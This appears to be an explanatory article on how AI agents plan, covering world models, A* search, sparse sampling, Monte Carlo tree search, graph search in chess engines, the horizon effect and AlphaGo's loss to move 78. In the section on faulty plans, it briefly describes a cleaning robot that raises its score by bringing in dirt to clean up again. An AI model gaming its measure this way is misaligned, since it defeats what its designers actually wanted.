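# Graph search and simulated scenarios in AI agent planning, and where this way of optimising outcomes fails

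## How an agent plans by searching and simulating

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences before taking any of them. A navigation system compares roads before the driver sets off. A chess program tries moves on an internal copy of the board, and some programs that run on large language models predict what a click will do to a web page before making it. Such a program is an agent, which Russell and Norvig (1995) define in *Intelligent Agents* as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, such as a robot's motors or a program's output. In *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning*, Geffner and Bonet (2013) describe planning as the model-based approach to autonomous behaviour, in which the agent derives its behaviour from a model of its actions, sensors and goals.

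### A small delivery problem

A van at a depot has a parcel for one customer, and its operator wants the lowest average delivery time. The direct road takes 38 minutes. The van can instead drive to a junction, where two other roads lead to the customer. The whole trip takes 40 minutes by the hill road. By the bridge road, it takes 35 minutes if the bridge is open and 95 if it is closed. The bridge is closed with probability 0.2, and nobody can see from the junction whether it is open.

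A state graph shows states as points and actions as arrows between them. A first sketch for the van has three points: depot, junction and customer. One arrow runs from the depot straight to the customer, and another from the depot to the junction. Two more run from the junction to the customer, one for the hill road and one for the bridge road. The whole trip takes 40 minutes by the hill road. The bridge road arrow forks into two possible outcomes, arrival after 35 minutes (probability 0.8) or after 95 minutes (probability 0.2).

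A state is a description of the situation that is sufficient for predicting what an action will do next. Here it includes the van's location, which the agent knows, and the condition of the bridge, which it does not, because the same turn at the junction has very different results depending on the bridge. A chess position likewise includes more than where the pieces stand. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, also counted whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. The rules on castling, capturing and draws depend on this information, which a photograph of the board does not show.

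The world model is whatever the agent uses to predict the next state from the current state and an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a function M, where M(s, a) is the predicted state after action a in state s. The van's world model consists of a few travel times and one probability. Platt's *Planning and Learning* distinguishes models that list every possible outcome with its probability from models that produce sample outcomes, as a simulator does. For the bridge, the first kind returns "open 0.8, closed 0.2", and the second returns "open" about four times in five.

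An agent also needs a horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* calls an agent with a horizon of one step greedy or myopic. Such an agent can compare arriving at the customer with arriving at the junction, but nothing beyond that. A horizon of two steps is enough to follow every route of the van to its end. Many tasks have no fixed horizon. For example, a robot carrying coffee to someone plans as far as the delivery, however many steps that takes.

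Finally, the objective is what the operator actually wants, and the evaluator is whatever scores a predicted state or plan. A bare goal such as "parcel delivered" would be a poor evaluator because all three routes achieve it. Russell and Norvig make the same point about a taxi, which can reach its destination by many sequences of turns, some quicker, safer or cheaper than others. The agent therefore needs a number (a utility) to compare them. For the van, the number is mean travel time, and lower is better. The bridge's mean is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 95 = 28 + 19 = 47 minutes.

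| Route | Bridge open (0.8) | Bridge closed (0.2) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct road | 38 min | 38 min | 38 min |
| Junction, then hill road | 40 min | 40 min | 40 min |
| Junction, then bridge | 35 min | 95 min | 47 min |

The direct road is the best choice. A planner that considers only the most likely case assumes that the bridge is open, compares 38, 40 and 35 minutes, and sends the van over the bridge. It predicts a trip of 35 minutes, but the average is 47, nine minutes longer than the direct road, because a closure, though unlikely, adds 60 minutes. If p is the probability of closure, the bridge takes 35 + 60p minutes on average, so it beats the direct road only when p is below 0.05.

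### The planning loop

Planning agents differ a great deal in their details, but most of them repeat the same cycle:

1. Propose some actions, or sequences of actions, that are possible in the current state.
2. Use the world model to predict the states that would follow.
3. Score the predicted states with the evaluator.
4. Choose the action or sequence with the best score.
5. Carry out the first step, or the first few.
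6. Observe what actually happened and start again from there.

Shannon's design for a chess computer contained the first four steps as separate subprograms. One listed the legal moves, another worked out the position after a given move, a third calculated a score f(P) for a position P, and a master program compared the results. His example score gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of available moves. The king counted 200 so that checkmate outweighed everything else.

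Such a program, looking one move ahead, picks the move that leads to the highest f(P). If it looks further, it must also predict the opponent's replies, and Shannon assumed that the opponent would always choose the one that lowered the score most. In his example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions to score. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. The van faces chance rather than an opponent, so its planner averages the scores of the possible outcomes instead of taking the lowest.

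A computer cannot follow every line of play in chess to the end. If it could, it would hardly need an evaluator, because the rules determine who has won. Shannon calculated that, with about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore stops at some horizon and uses the evaluator's score to estimate the result of the rest of the game. Its search algorithm determines which possibilities it examines.

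In steps five and six, the agent replans. It executes only the beginning of a plan, observes the result and plans again. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes LeCun's design for an agent in which one module finds the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, then outputs only the first action. Replanning limits the damage from a bad prediction about later steps, because the agent can revise those steps before taking them, but it cannot undo a step already taken. When the van meets a closed bridge, the agent can plan a detour, but the 95 minutes already include that detour.

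Planning also uses up time in which the agent could be acting. *Agent Design Space* illustrates this with an algorithm whose best answer improves as it runs while a penalty for waiting grows. The agent does best to stop after about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 units it would have done better to act on its first guess. Similarly, a delivery robot about to run into someone in a corridor does better to make a decent swerve now than to find the ideal path a few seconds later.

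Shannon's program depended on people for both the rules of chess and the formula for scoring positions, and later systems learned more of these parts from data. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a Go program built at Google DeepMind. One neural network gave a probability to each legal move in the positions the search reached, which steered the search towards the likelier moves first, and another estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo beat the European champion five games to none, but it still had the rules of Go built in. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learned its own world model as well. MuZero matched AlphaZero, a program that did have the rules, in Go, chess and shogi.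 More recent work uses language models in the same loop. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys many systems in which the state is a partly written chain of reasoning and an action adds the next step. In some of these, a single language model both predicts the next state and scores it. Li and colleagues cover the related case of agents that act on websites, code and software tools, with models that predict the next page, the output of a terminal or a user's reply.

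### Agents that react instead of planning

A reactive agent maps what it perceives directly to an action. Russell and Norvig give the example of a driving program with the rule "if the car in front is braking, then brake". The designer predicted the collision beforehand and stored the conclusion as a rule, so the program doesn't predict it. The textbook chapter *Agents That Plan* describes this as a trade between memory and computation, since designers, learning or evolution have already selected the agent's actions and it has little left to compute.

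An agent can't store an answer for every situation in a rich environment. Russell and Norvig put the size of a complete table for chess at about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, so reactive agents rely on general rules or trained networks that cover many situations. These are fast, and they work as long as the conditions behind them hold. If the van follows the rule "at the depot, take the direct road", it does exactly as well as the best planner with almost no computation. Suppose roadworks then raise the direct road's time to 50 minutes. A planner with the new figure compares 50, 40 and 47 minutes and switches to the hill road, but a van following the rule keeps taking the direct road until someone rewrites the rule.

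Still, a well-trained reactive policy can be strong. One of the networks behind AlphaGo, choosing moves with no search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move. Lookahead added a good deal more strength. The complete single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. The gain from planning also varies with the task. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained MuZero more simulations per move in Atari video games, its scores rose only slightly and levelled off at around 100 simulations, whereas the effect in Go was much stronger. They suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate for Atari. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which means choosing moves directly from its trained policy. They interpret this as a sign that the policy had learned much of the benefit of search during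 training.

An agent built on a language model does not necessarily plan. According to Li and colleagues, many such agents "remain largely reactive". A web agent may pick a link without a model of how pages change from click to click, and a coding agent may patch a file without simulating how the change will affect the running program.

### Three ways a plan can go wrong

Russell and Norvig say that what is rational depends on four things: the performance measure, what the agent has perceived so far, what it knows about the environment, and which actions it can perform. A planner can carry out every step of the loop correctly and still choose badly because one of these inputs is faulty. The faults fall into three groups, any of which can send the van down the wrong road.

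An agent can do the arithmetic correctly and still choose the wrong route if its prediction is wrong. Suppose it has the travel times right but believes that the bridge is closed on only 2% of days. It calculates a mean of 0.98 × 35 + 0.02 × 95 = 36.2 minutes and takes the bridge because this is less than 38, although the true mean is still 47.

The score can be wrong even when every prediction is right. If the operator rates routes by the share of parcels that arrive within 36 minutes, the bridge scores 80% and the other two routes score zero, so the planner picks the bridge even though it has the worst average time. Russell and Norvig give the example of a cleaning robot whose designers measure success by the amount of dirt it cleans up. The robot can raise its score by bringing in dirt every morning and cleaning it up again. The designers wanted a clean floor, which is harder to measure.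 Shannon described a milder version of this problem in chess. Halfway through an exchange of queens, a simple count of pieces shows one side a queen ahead, though the other side is about to recapture. He therefore wanted the program to apply its score only in settled positions.

The third fault is an option or event that the agent never considered. If the planner's list of routes leaves out the direct road, it compares 40 minutes with 47 and chooses the hill road, losing two minutes even though its predictions and scoring were correct. Programs that save time by screening out unpromising actions run this risk constantly. Shannon cautioned against screening out chess moves that only look bad at first sight, because a move that leaves a piece open to capture is often very strong. An agent can also leave out events, as the planner that assumed the bridge was open did when it never considered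 a closure.

A bad result is weak evidence of any of these faults. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses a quiet street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen from an airliner. They argue that crossing was rational because he had no way to foresee the door. Stepping into a busy road without looking would not be rational, because he could have looked first and it would have been sensible to do so. Good results can also mislead. A van that takes the bridge arrives three minutes ahead of one on the direct road on four days out of five, so a run of successful trips can easily make the bridge look like the better plan even though it is the worse one.

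## Searching a graph of possible states

The van's planner can score every route because there are only three. A national road map has far too many routes to list, so a planner using that map needs a way to find the best route without examining most of the others.

### Finding the cheapest path with A*

A* (pronounced "A-star") finds the cheapest path through a state graph without examining the whole graph. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, gave each state n a score with two parts:

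f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. For a road map, they suggest estimating h(n) by the airline distance to the destination, since no road can be shorter. A planner that measures cost in minutes can divide this distance by the van's top speed.

The search keeps a list of open states, which it has reached but not yet looked beyond. At first the list holds only the start. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

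1. Take the open state with the lowest f.
2. If it is the goal, stop and trace the path back to the start.
3. Otherwise, close it and work out g and f for every state that one action can reach from it.
4. Add those states to the open list. If the search had already reached one of them, keep only the cheaper path, and reopen a closed state if the new path is the cheaper one.

A more detailed version of the van's map can show how A* works. The direct road now passes through a town, 20 minutes from the depot and 18 from the customer. The junction is 12 minutes from the depot. From there, the hill road takes 14 minutes to reach a ridge and another 14 to reach the customer. An 11-minute link road joins the junction to the town. A quarry lies 8 minutes from the depot in the wrong direction, and a 25-minute track connects it to the ridge. This map leaves out the bridge, whose travel time is uncertain.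 The estimates h are 30 minutes for the depot, 33 for the quarry, 22 for the junction, 17 for the town, 10 for the ridge and 0 for the customer.

| State taken | Its f | What the search finds from there |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0 + 30 = 30 | Junction 12 + 22 = 34; town 20 + 17 = 37; quarry 8 + 33 = 41 |
| Junction | 34 | Ridge 26 + 10 = 36; the town again after 23 minutes, slower than the 20 already known |
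| Ridge | 36 | Customer 40 + 0 = 40 |
| Town | 37 | Customer 38 + 0 = 38, which replaces 40 |
| Customer | 38 | The search stops |

After expanding the ridge, the search has a complete route of 40 minutes. It continues because the town's f of 37 means a route through the town could be faster, and it finds one. At the end, only the quarry is still open. Any route through it takes at least 41 minutes, so A* never explores the roads beyond it.

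The result is certain to be the best path as long as h never exceeds the true remaining cost. Suppose A* were about to accept a route that costs more than the best one. Some state on the best route would still be open, and the search would already have reached it by its cheapest path. Its g would be exact and its h no higher than the true remaining cost, so its f could not exceed the cost of the best route. A* would therefore have taken that state before accepting the worse route. In the example, the town was such a state while the 40-minute route was on the list. Hart and colleagues also require every action to cost at least some fixed amount, since otherwise the search could follow an endless chain of steps with ever smaller costs.

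An estimate that is too high removes the guarantee. If the planner estimated the drive from the town to the customer at 25 minutes instead of 18, the town's f would be 45. The search would then return the 40-minute hill road, which is two minutes slower than the best route.

An estimate of zero everywhere is always safe but gives no guidance, so the search spreads outwards in order of travel time and examines the quarry too. The closer h comes to the true travel time without exceeding it, the fewer states A* generally examines. Hart and colleagues prove that if the estimates are consistent, meaning that h never falls by more than the travel time from one state to the next, no other algorithm with the same information and guarantee examines fewer states.

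Both conditions are easy to meet on a road map but hard elsewhere. Wei and colleagues point out that accurate, general estimates are difficult to design for open-ended reasoning. Chess has nothing like a straight-line distance to checkmate, and an opponent chooses half the moves. Chance also makes planning harder, because an action with several possible outcomes no longer leads along a single path.

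### How fast the possibilities multiply

An agent that can take b actions in each state and looks d steps ahead has b^d sequences to consider. With three actions, that is 59,049 at ten steps and about 3.5 billion at twenty. In two-player games, alpha–beta pruning avoids part of the work without changing the answer. In Shannon's example, White's first move guarantees a score of +1. As soon as the program finds a reply to White's second possible move that leaves White below +1, it can reject that second option without examining Black's other replies. At best, pruning reduces the number of positions examined from b^d to about b^(d/2), so the program can look twice as deep with the same amount of computation.

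Chance makes the tree wider still, since each action can lead to many states. A planner that listed every outcome of every action would need a tree whose size depended on the number of possible states, which may be infinite. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) showed that a planner can avoid this if it has a simulator that returns a random next state and a reward for any state and action. From the current state, the planner simulates each of its k actions C times. It repeats this from each sampled state, down to a depth of H. It gives the states at the bottom a value of zero and works upwards. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the C sampled next states, and a state's value is that of its best action.

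This takes on the order of (kC)^H simulator calls, regardless of the number of states. The accuracy of an average depends mainly on the size of the sample, not the size of the population, which is why a pollster can use similar sample sizes for a city and a country. Errors also stay bounded as values are passed up from level to level, because each step discounts later rewards by a factor γ, which is below 1. If each average is off by at most λ, and the values one level down are off by at most α, the values above them are off by at most γ(λ + α). Over H levels, the total error stays below λ/(1 − γ) + γ^H·Vmax, where Vmax is the largest total reward the agent could collect. Taking more samples reduces the first term, and searching deeper reduces the second.

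The van example shows why C can't be very small. With three simulated crossings, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of them meets a closed bridge. If none does, the planner estimates 35 minutes for the bridge route and wrongly chooses it over the direct road. With ten crossings, the chance of that mistake falls to 11%.

Strict guarantees require an impractically large tree. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted error of a tenth of Vmax, the formulas that Kearns and colleagues give for C and H require a depth of 79 and more than 50 billion samples per action, which makes a tree of over 10^800 states. They suggest several ways to reduce the computation, such as sampling less at deeper levels, which reduces the running time to its square root, and replacing the zeros at the bottom of the tree with an estimated value.

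They also prove that no planner can avoid this growth with the horizon in general. Their example is a tree in which every state offers two actions and a single final state, chosen at random, contains a reward. Nothing on the way indicates where the reward is, so any planner needs on the order of 2^H simulator calls to find it, or about a billion at 30 steps. A planner can do better only with some help before the end, such as an evaluator that identifies good states early, a prior that points to likely actions, or many routes that lead to the same states.

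### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on hopeless actions as on good ones. If a planner could rule out half of the actions at every level, it would cut the work of a search of depth D by a factor of 2^D. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, used this observation to motivate a planner that decides where to sample next from the results it already has. Their algorithm, UCT, is the basis of most later versions of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree through repeated simulations. Each simulation has four phases:

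1. Selection: start at the current state and follow the most promising action at each step until the path leaves the stored tree.
2. Expansion: add the new state to the tree.
3. Evaluation: score the new state, either with a rollout to the end of the task or with a trained value function.
4. Backup: pass the score back along the path, and update the average value and visit count of every action on it.

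The "most promising" actions have to include ones the search has hardly tried. A gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts has the same problem, since always playing the machine with the best average so far risks missing a better one that started badly. The UCB1 rule adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / s) to each machine's average, where t is the total number of plays and s is the number of plays on that machine. After 100 plays, a machine tried 90 times gets a bonus of 0.32 and one tried 10 times gets 0.96. If their averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the gambler should play the second machine next, because its total of 1.16 is higher than the first machine's 1.12.

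UCT treats every state in the tree as its own row of machines. In state s it selects the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + 2C·√(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

where Q is the action's average result, N(s) counts the visits to the state, N(s, a) counts how often the search took the action there, and C is a constant that sets the amount of exploration. The slot machines in a tree do not have fixed payouts, because the results of an action improve as the search below it learns to choose better. Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that the method works despite this drift. With a finite horizon, the error in the estimated value at the root shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n after n simulations, and the probability of choosing the wrong action falls to zero.

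The tests of UCT used artificial two-player games with random values for the moves, averaging 200 runs on each of 200 game trees. The number of simulations UCT needed to settle on the right move grew roughly as b^(d/2), where b is the number of moves available at each position and d is the depth of the tree. This is much like alpha–beta pruning. Uniform random sampling levelled off at a substantial error rate. UCT could be faster than alpha–beta if the user accepted a small chance of error, and it can return a usable answer at any time.

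One objection to using UCB1 for planning is that it is a rule for gamblers, who lose money on every bad play. A bad simulation uses only computing time, and the planner needs only its final choice to be good, so it can test doubtful actions more than UCB1 does. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue from theory and experiments that UCT is unlikely to be the best form of tree search for an agent that plans as it goes.

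Programs in the AlphaZero family use a related rule, PUCT, which adds a trained prior P:

a = argmax [ Q(s, a) + c·P(s, a)·√(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a)) ]

The total is the number of times the search has taken any action in that state, and "argmax" means the action for which the expression is largest. An action with a prior of 0.3 starts with 30 times the bonus of one with a prior of 0.01, so the search tries it much sooner. The bonus shrinks with each visit to the action, so the choice gradually comes to depend more on the measured average. This lets a program concentrate on a few moves in a position with dozens, but it relies on the prior to include the right ones.

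### Four simulations by hand

The van's original problem, with the uncertain bridge, is small enough to work through with PUCT step by step. The score is the number of minutes saved compared with a 40-minute trip, so the direct road scores +2, the hill road 0, and the bridge +5 if open and −55 if closed. Untried actions count as 0, and c is 10. We assume that the prior at the depot is 0.4 for the direct road and 0.6 for the junction, and that the prior at the junction is 0.3 for the hill road and 0.7 for the bridge.

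| Simulation | PUCT value of direct road | PUCT value of junction | Path | Score | Junction's average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Junction | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3 + 3.0 = 6.0 | Junction, bridge | +5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 4 + 2.8 = 6.8 | Junction, bridge | −55 | −15.7 |
| 4 | 6.9 | −15.7 + 2.6 = −13.1 | Direct road | +2 | −15.7 |

In the first simulation, no action has any visits, so both values are zero and the higher prior breaks the tie. The search adds the junction to the tree, and the evaluator estimates, too optimistically, that the van will save three minutes from there.

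The second simulation returns to the junction. The search has tried neither of the roads beyond it, so the prior again breaks the tie and the van takes the bridge. The simulated bridge is open, so the score is +5. Backup raises the junction's average to (3 + 5)/2 = 4.

In the third simulation, the bridge has a value of 5 + 10 × 0.7 × 1/2 = 8.5 at the junction, against 3 for the hill road, so the simulation takes the bridge. This time the simulated bridge is closed. The score of −55 lowers the junction's average to (3 + 5 − 55)/3, or about −15.7, and the fourth simulation takes the direct road.

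After four simulations, the agent has to choose an action. Kocsis and Szepesvári's algorithm returns the one with the best average, which is the direct road. AlphaZero's usual rule takes the action with the most visits, because a high average from only a few visits can be luck. That action is still the junction, with three visits to the direct road's one. The next three simulations all go to the direct road, and from then on both rules pick it.

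The search has not tried the hill road, and the bad result at the bridge now counts against every route beyond the junction. With these settings, the search runs about 145 simulations before it visits the junction again. The delay does no harm here because the direct road is the best option, but a search can be this slow to recover when its first results for a good action happen to be bad.

### When branches meet

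A search tree stores each route separately. In the road map above, the town would appear once after the depot and again after the junction, with separate copies of all the roads beyond it. This duplication grows quickly with depth. On a grid where each step goes either north or east, there are 1,024 sequences of ten steps but only 11 possible endpoints. A tree of all the sequences has 2,047 nodes, while a graph that merges identical positions has 66.

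A* handles merging easily, because it only has to keep the shortest path found to each state. Cycles aren't a problem either, since driving in a circle always makes the route longer. Monte Carlo search is harder to adapt, because its values are averages over visits, and a shared state can be visited from several parents.

Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, worked out a solution for chess and for crazyhouse, a variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. In both games, different move orders often lead to the same position. Suppose the search reaches such a position ten times from parent A, with an average value of 0.6 from the first player's point of view. It then reaches the position 90 times from parent B and finds a strong reply for the opponent, so those visits average only 0.1. The hundred visits together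 average 0.15, but the arrow from A still has its old value of 0.6, so the search may keep choosing that move.

Updating every parent after each visit would correct this, but it becomes expensive in a large graph and has harmful side effects of its own. Czech and colleagues instead store values both on the arrows and in the shared states. When the search follows an arrow to a shared state, it compares the two values. If they differ by more than 0.01, it stops there and sends back a correction, without using the neural network. The correction is the score that would bring the arrow's average into line with the shared state's value, limited to the normal range of −1 to 1. In the example, the exact correction would be 11 × 0.15 − 10 × 0.6 = −4.35, so the search sends back −1 and the arrow's average drops from 0.6 to 0.45. After four such corrections it reaches 0.15. (The formula printed in the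 paper has a plus sign that would push the average the wrong way; this calculation uses a minus, in keeping with the stated purpose.)

A search that merges identical states also has to handle cycles. A van can drive from the depot to the junction and back, and chess players can repeat a position, so the search could loop for ever. Czech and colleagues prevent this by making the number of moves played part of each state's identity. The same position after 10 moves and after 12 then counts as two states, so no path can return to a state it has already visited. However, this means the search does not merge positions reached after different numbers of moves.

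Merging also assumes that the history of a position does not matter. In chess it sometimes does, because a repeated position can lead to a draw and the neural network may use previous moves as input. Czech and colleagues report that the assumption caused no major problem in practice.

The graph used 30 to 70% less memory than the tree, depending on the position. Most of the saving comes from storing fewer priors, because every stored state needs a probability for each of its legal moves. To measure playing strength, the researchers kept the trained networks fixed and gave the program five seconds per move. They reported the results in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. In crazyhouse, the graph alone added about 110 points, equivalent to an expected score of 65% against the original program.

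They also made four other changes to the search. One follows a random detour in about 1% of simulations, which helps with slow recoveries like the one at the junction, and alone added about 100 points. Another marks positions as won, lost or drawn once the search has proved the result. A third uses average values as well as visits to choose the final move, and the last makes the search look at checks early. All the changes together gained about 310 points in crazyhouse, an expected score of 86%, but only about 69 points in chess, or 60%.

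Part of the graph search's benefit could have come from not running the network twice on the same position. To test this, Czech and colleagues compared graph search in crazyhouse with a tree search that copied network results from a lookup table. Graph search was stronger at every time limit, and its lead grew slightly with more time, so sharing search results also helps. These tests all used one engine and two closely related games, so the size of the gain elsewhere is uncertain.

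### What search adds to a trained network

Adding search to a program that has none usually helps much more than improving the search of a program that already has it. The original AlphaGo gives a rough idea of the gain. Without lookahead, its policy network scored 85% against the program Pachi, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. The complete version lost one game in 495, which corresponds to a lead of nearly 1,100 points over its opponents. If those opponents were about as strong as Pachi, lookahead and the value estimates it used added about 800 points. This is only approximate, because the opponents were not the same and one more loss would have lowered the second figure by about 120 points.

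The next major version, AlphaGo Zero, used search to train its network as well as to choose moves. It started from random play with only the rules of Go. In each game against itself, tree search chose the moves, and the network then learned to predict both the search's choices and the winner. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger, which produced better moves to learn from. The network itself thus gained some of the benefit of search.

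*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion, had a rating of 3,144, and its successor AlphaGo Lee had 3,739. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 1,446 points over AlphaGo Lee implies that it would lose about one game in 4,000. DeepMind (2017) reports that it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated a champion. This fits the ratings, but the same score would not be surprising with a 700-point lead either.

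These ratings do not measure the value of lookahead during play, because all three programs used search and their networks differed. The crazyhouse and chess results isolate the effect of search better, because the network stayed the same. In those results, the improved search had a small advantage over the ordinary AlphaZero search with only a few network evaluations per move, and the advantage grew with more time per move.

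## What a narrow or shallow search misses

A planner with a perfect world model can still choose badly if its search never reaches the option or event that matters. If the van's planner leaves the direct road off its list, the best plan it can find takes 40 minutes. Running the search longer doesn't help, because extra simulations only refine the estimates for routes already on the list.

Usually a search omits an option only partly. It may examine the option but stop too soon, or visit it so rarely that leaving it out would make little difference.

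### Losses pushed past the horizon

In the 1970s the computer-chess researcher Hans Berliner described the horizon effect, in which a program that looks only a fixed number of moves ahead can make a bad position worse. Many chess programs searched to a set depth and then counted the pieces. If a program could delay an unavoidable loss past the last move it examined, the score did not include that loss.

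Suppose Black has trapped a white bishop, worth 3 points, and will capture it on the fourth move from now, counting both sides' moves. A program playing White searches four moves ahead, finds the capture after every quiet move, and scores each of those moves −3. White can also push a pawn to attack Black's queen. Black has to take the pawn, which delays the bishop's capture to the sixth move. The search now counts the lost pawn but not the lost bishop and scores this line −1, so the program gives up the pawn. On its next turn it faces the same choice, and if another pawn can attack something, it gives that one up too, but it still loses the bishop in the end.

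A six-move search reaches the capture that the first sacrifice delayed, so that sacrifice now scores −4, against −3 for a quiet move. But two sacrifices in a row delay the capture until the eighth move and score −2, so White still gives up pawns. Sacrificing pawns stops improving the score only at a depth of eight, because White would need to give up three pawns to hide the loss of a piece worth three. The same thing can happen without an opponent. If the van's planner looked exactly an hour ahead, a five-minute detour that postponed a ten-minute fuel stop until after the hour would look like a saving.

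The usual remedy is to search further in unsettled positions. Shannon wanted to score only settled ones, and many later programs continue past their normal depth until they run out of captures. This takes fairly little extra computation, since only a few of the legal moves in a position are captures. However, the program's rule for recognising unsettled positions can miss some. In the example, White is to move at the end of the four-move search and no exchange is under way, so a rule that follows only captures may stop there and still count White as just one pawn down. A rule that also covers attacked pieces with no escape would find the loss, but it would extend many more lines.

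### Traps that averaging hides

Monte Carlo tree search has no single cut-off depth, but it values moves by averaging, and an average can hide one decisive reply. Suppose a move leaves the opponent 30 replies. Twenty-nine of them leave the first player with a position worth 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the other wins for the opponent. If the search has sampled all the replies equally, the move's average is (29 × 0.5 − 1)/30 = 0.45, which looks better than a safe move worth 0.4. A competent opponent will play the winning reply, so the move's real value is −1. Averaging is appropriate for the van only because it faces chance rather than an opponent.

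UCT eventually corrects such averages because it also chooses the opponent's replies by their results, so its visits shift towards the winning reply. But the shift starts only once that reply has produced good results, and when the win takes several exact moves, the first of them can score no better than the alternatives for a long time.

*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) studies this problem in chess. It defines a trap as a position in which the opponent has a guaranteed win within a given number of moves. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, the player replies, and the opponent wins whatever the reply. A level-5 trap requires three exact moves by the opponent. If only one move in 30 works at each of the opponent's turns, random play finds a level-3 win about once in 900 attempts and a level-5 win about once in 27,000.

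Such traps are common in chess, even between strong players. The researchers looked at the positions in 200 grandmaster games after 47 moves, counting both sides, and found that in about 12% of them the player to move could step into a trap of level 5 or lower. Go depends on territory across the whole board, so a game is very unlikely to end so abruptly. The researchers suggest that this difference helps explain why UCT had done well in Go but not in chess.

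The test let UCT examine as many positions as a minimax search would need to find the trap. Minimax, like Shannon's program, assumes the best reply at every turn. A correct search would give the move into the trap a value of −1.

| Trap on the board | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
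| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT rated the losing move below its top-ranked move on all four boards, but at the two deeper levels the difference was 0.01 or less. The researchers then started the search inside the trap, so that every simulation passed through it, and allowed ten times the effort minimax needed. UCT's value fell to −1 for the level-3 trap but stayed above −0.15 for level 5. It also missed the level-7 win in most runs. In the level-5 trap, the search spent nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than the five moves that mattered.

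These measurements come from a handful of boards, and this version of UCT had no trained network. AlphaZero later played chess extremely well with a related search, which suggests good priors and position estimates lead the search to many of these wins. A program can also check for short traps with a separate minimax search. Finding a level-5 trap requires searching to a depth of six, which is about 729 million positions with 30 moves at each turn. Ideal pruning reduces this to about 54,000, but each further pair of moves multiplies even the pruned figure by 30. Czech and colleagues' method of marking proven wins and losses prevents other results from diluting a proof, but the search still has to find the proof.

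### Moves that the prior starves

A trained prior reduces the time a search spends on bad moves, but it can also keep the search from trying a good one. Under the PUCT rule, whether an untried move gets searched depends on its exploration bonus, which is proportional to its prior. With c = 1.5 and a prior of 0.0001, the bonus after 10,000 visits to the position is only 1.5 × 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.015.

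Suppose the program starts an untried move at a value 0.1 below that of its current best move. The search will not try the move until its bonus reaches about 0.1, which takes roughly 444,000 visits. The bonus grows with the square root of the visits, so a move that starts 0.5 behind needs 25 times as many, or about 11 million. If the prior is exactly zero, the move is never tried, like the road missing from the van's list.

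A famous possible example comes from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world Go titles. Lee lost the first three games. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game, until Lee played move 78, which commentators called brilliant. AlphaGo replied with a mistake and resigned after move 180. Google put the chance of anyone playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000, and a popular explanation is that AlphaGo's search ignored the move because it seemed so unlikely.

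DeepMind's account supports this only in part. According to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis said that AlphaGo's value network put its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the figure fell sharply only at move 87. Once Lee had played move 78, its prior no longer mattered, because the search started from the new position. AlphaGo must also have misjudged that position or missed the best moves that followed. A low prior also doesn't always prevent the search from finding a good move. Google gives the same 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, and AlphaGo chose it. Whether the search gave move 78 too little attention depends on how many visits the move received before Lee played it, and none of these statements gives that number. beSUCCESS quotes David Silver, AlphaGo's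 lead researcher, as saying that because the program taught itself, it was hard to say where holes in its knowledge would occur.

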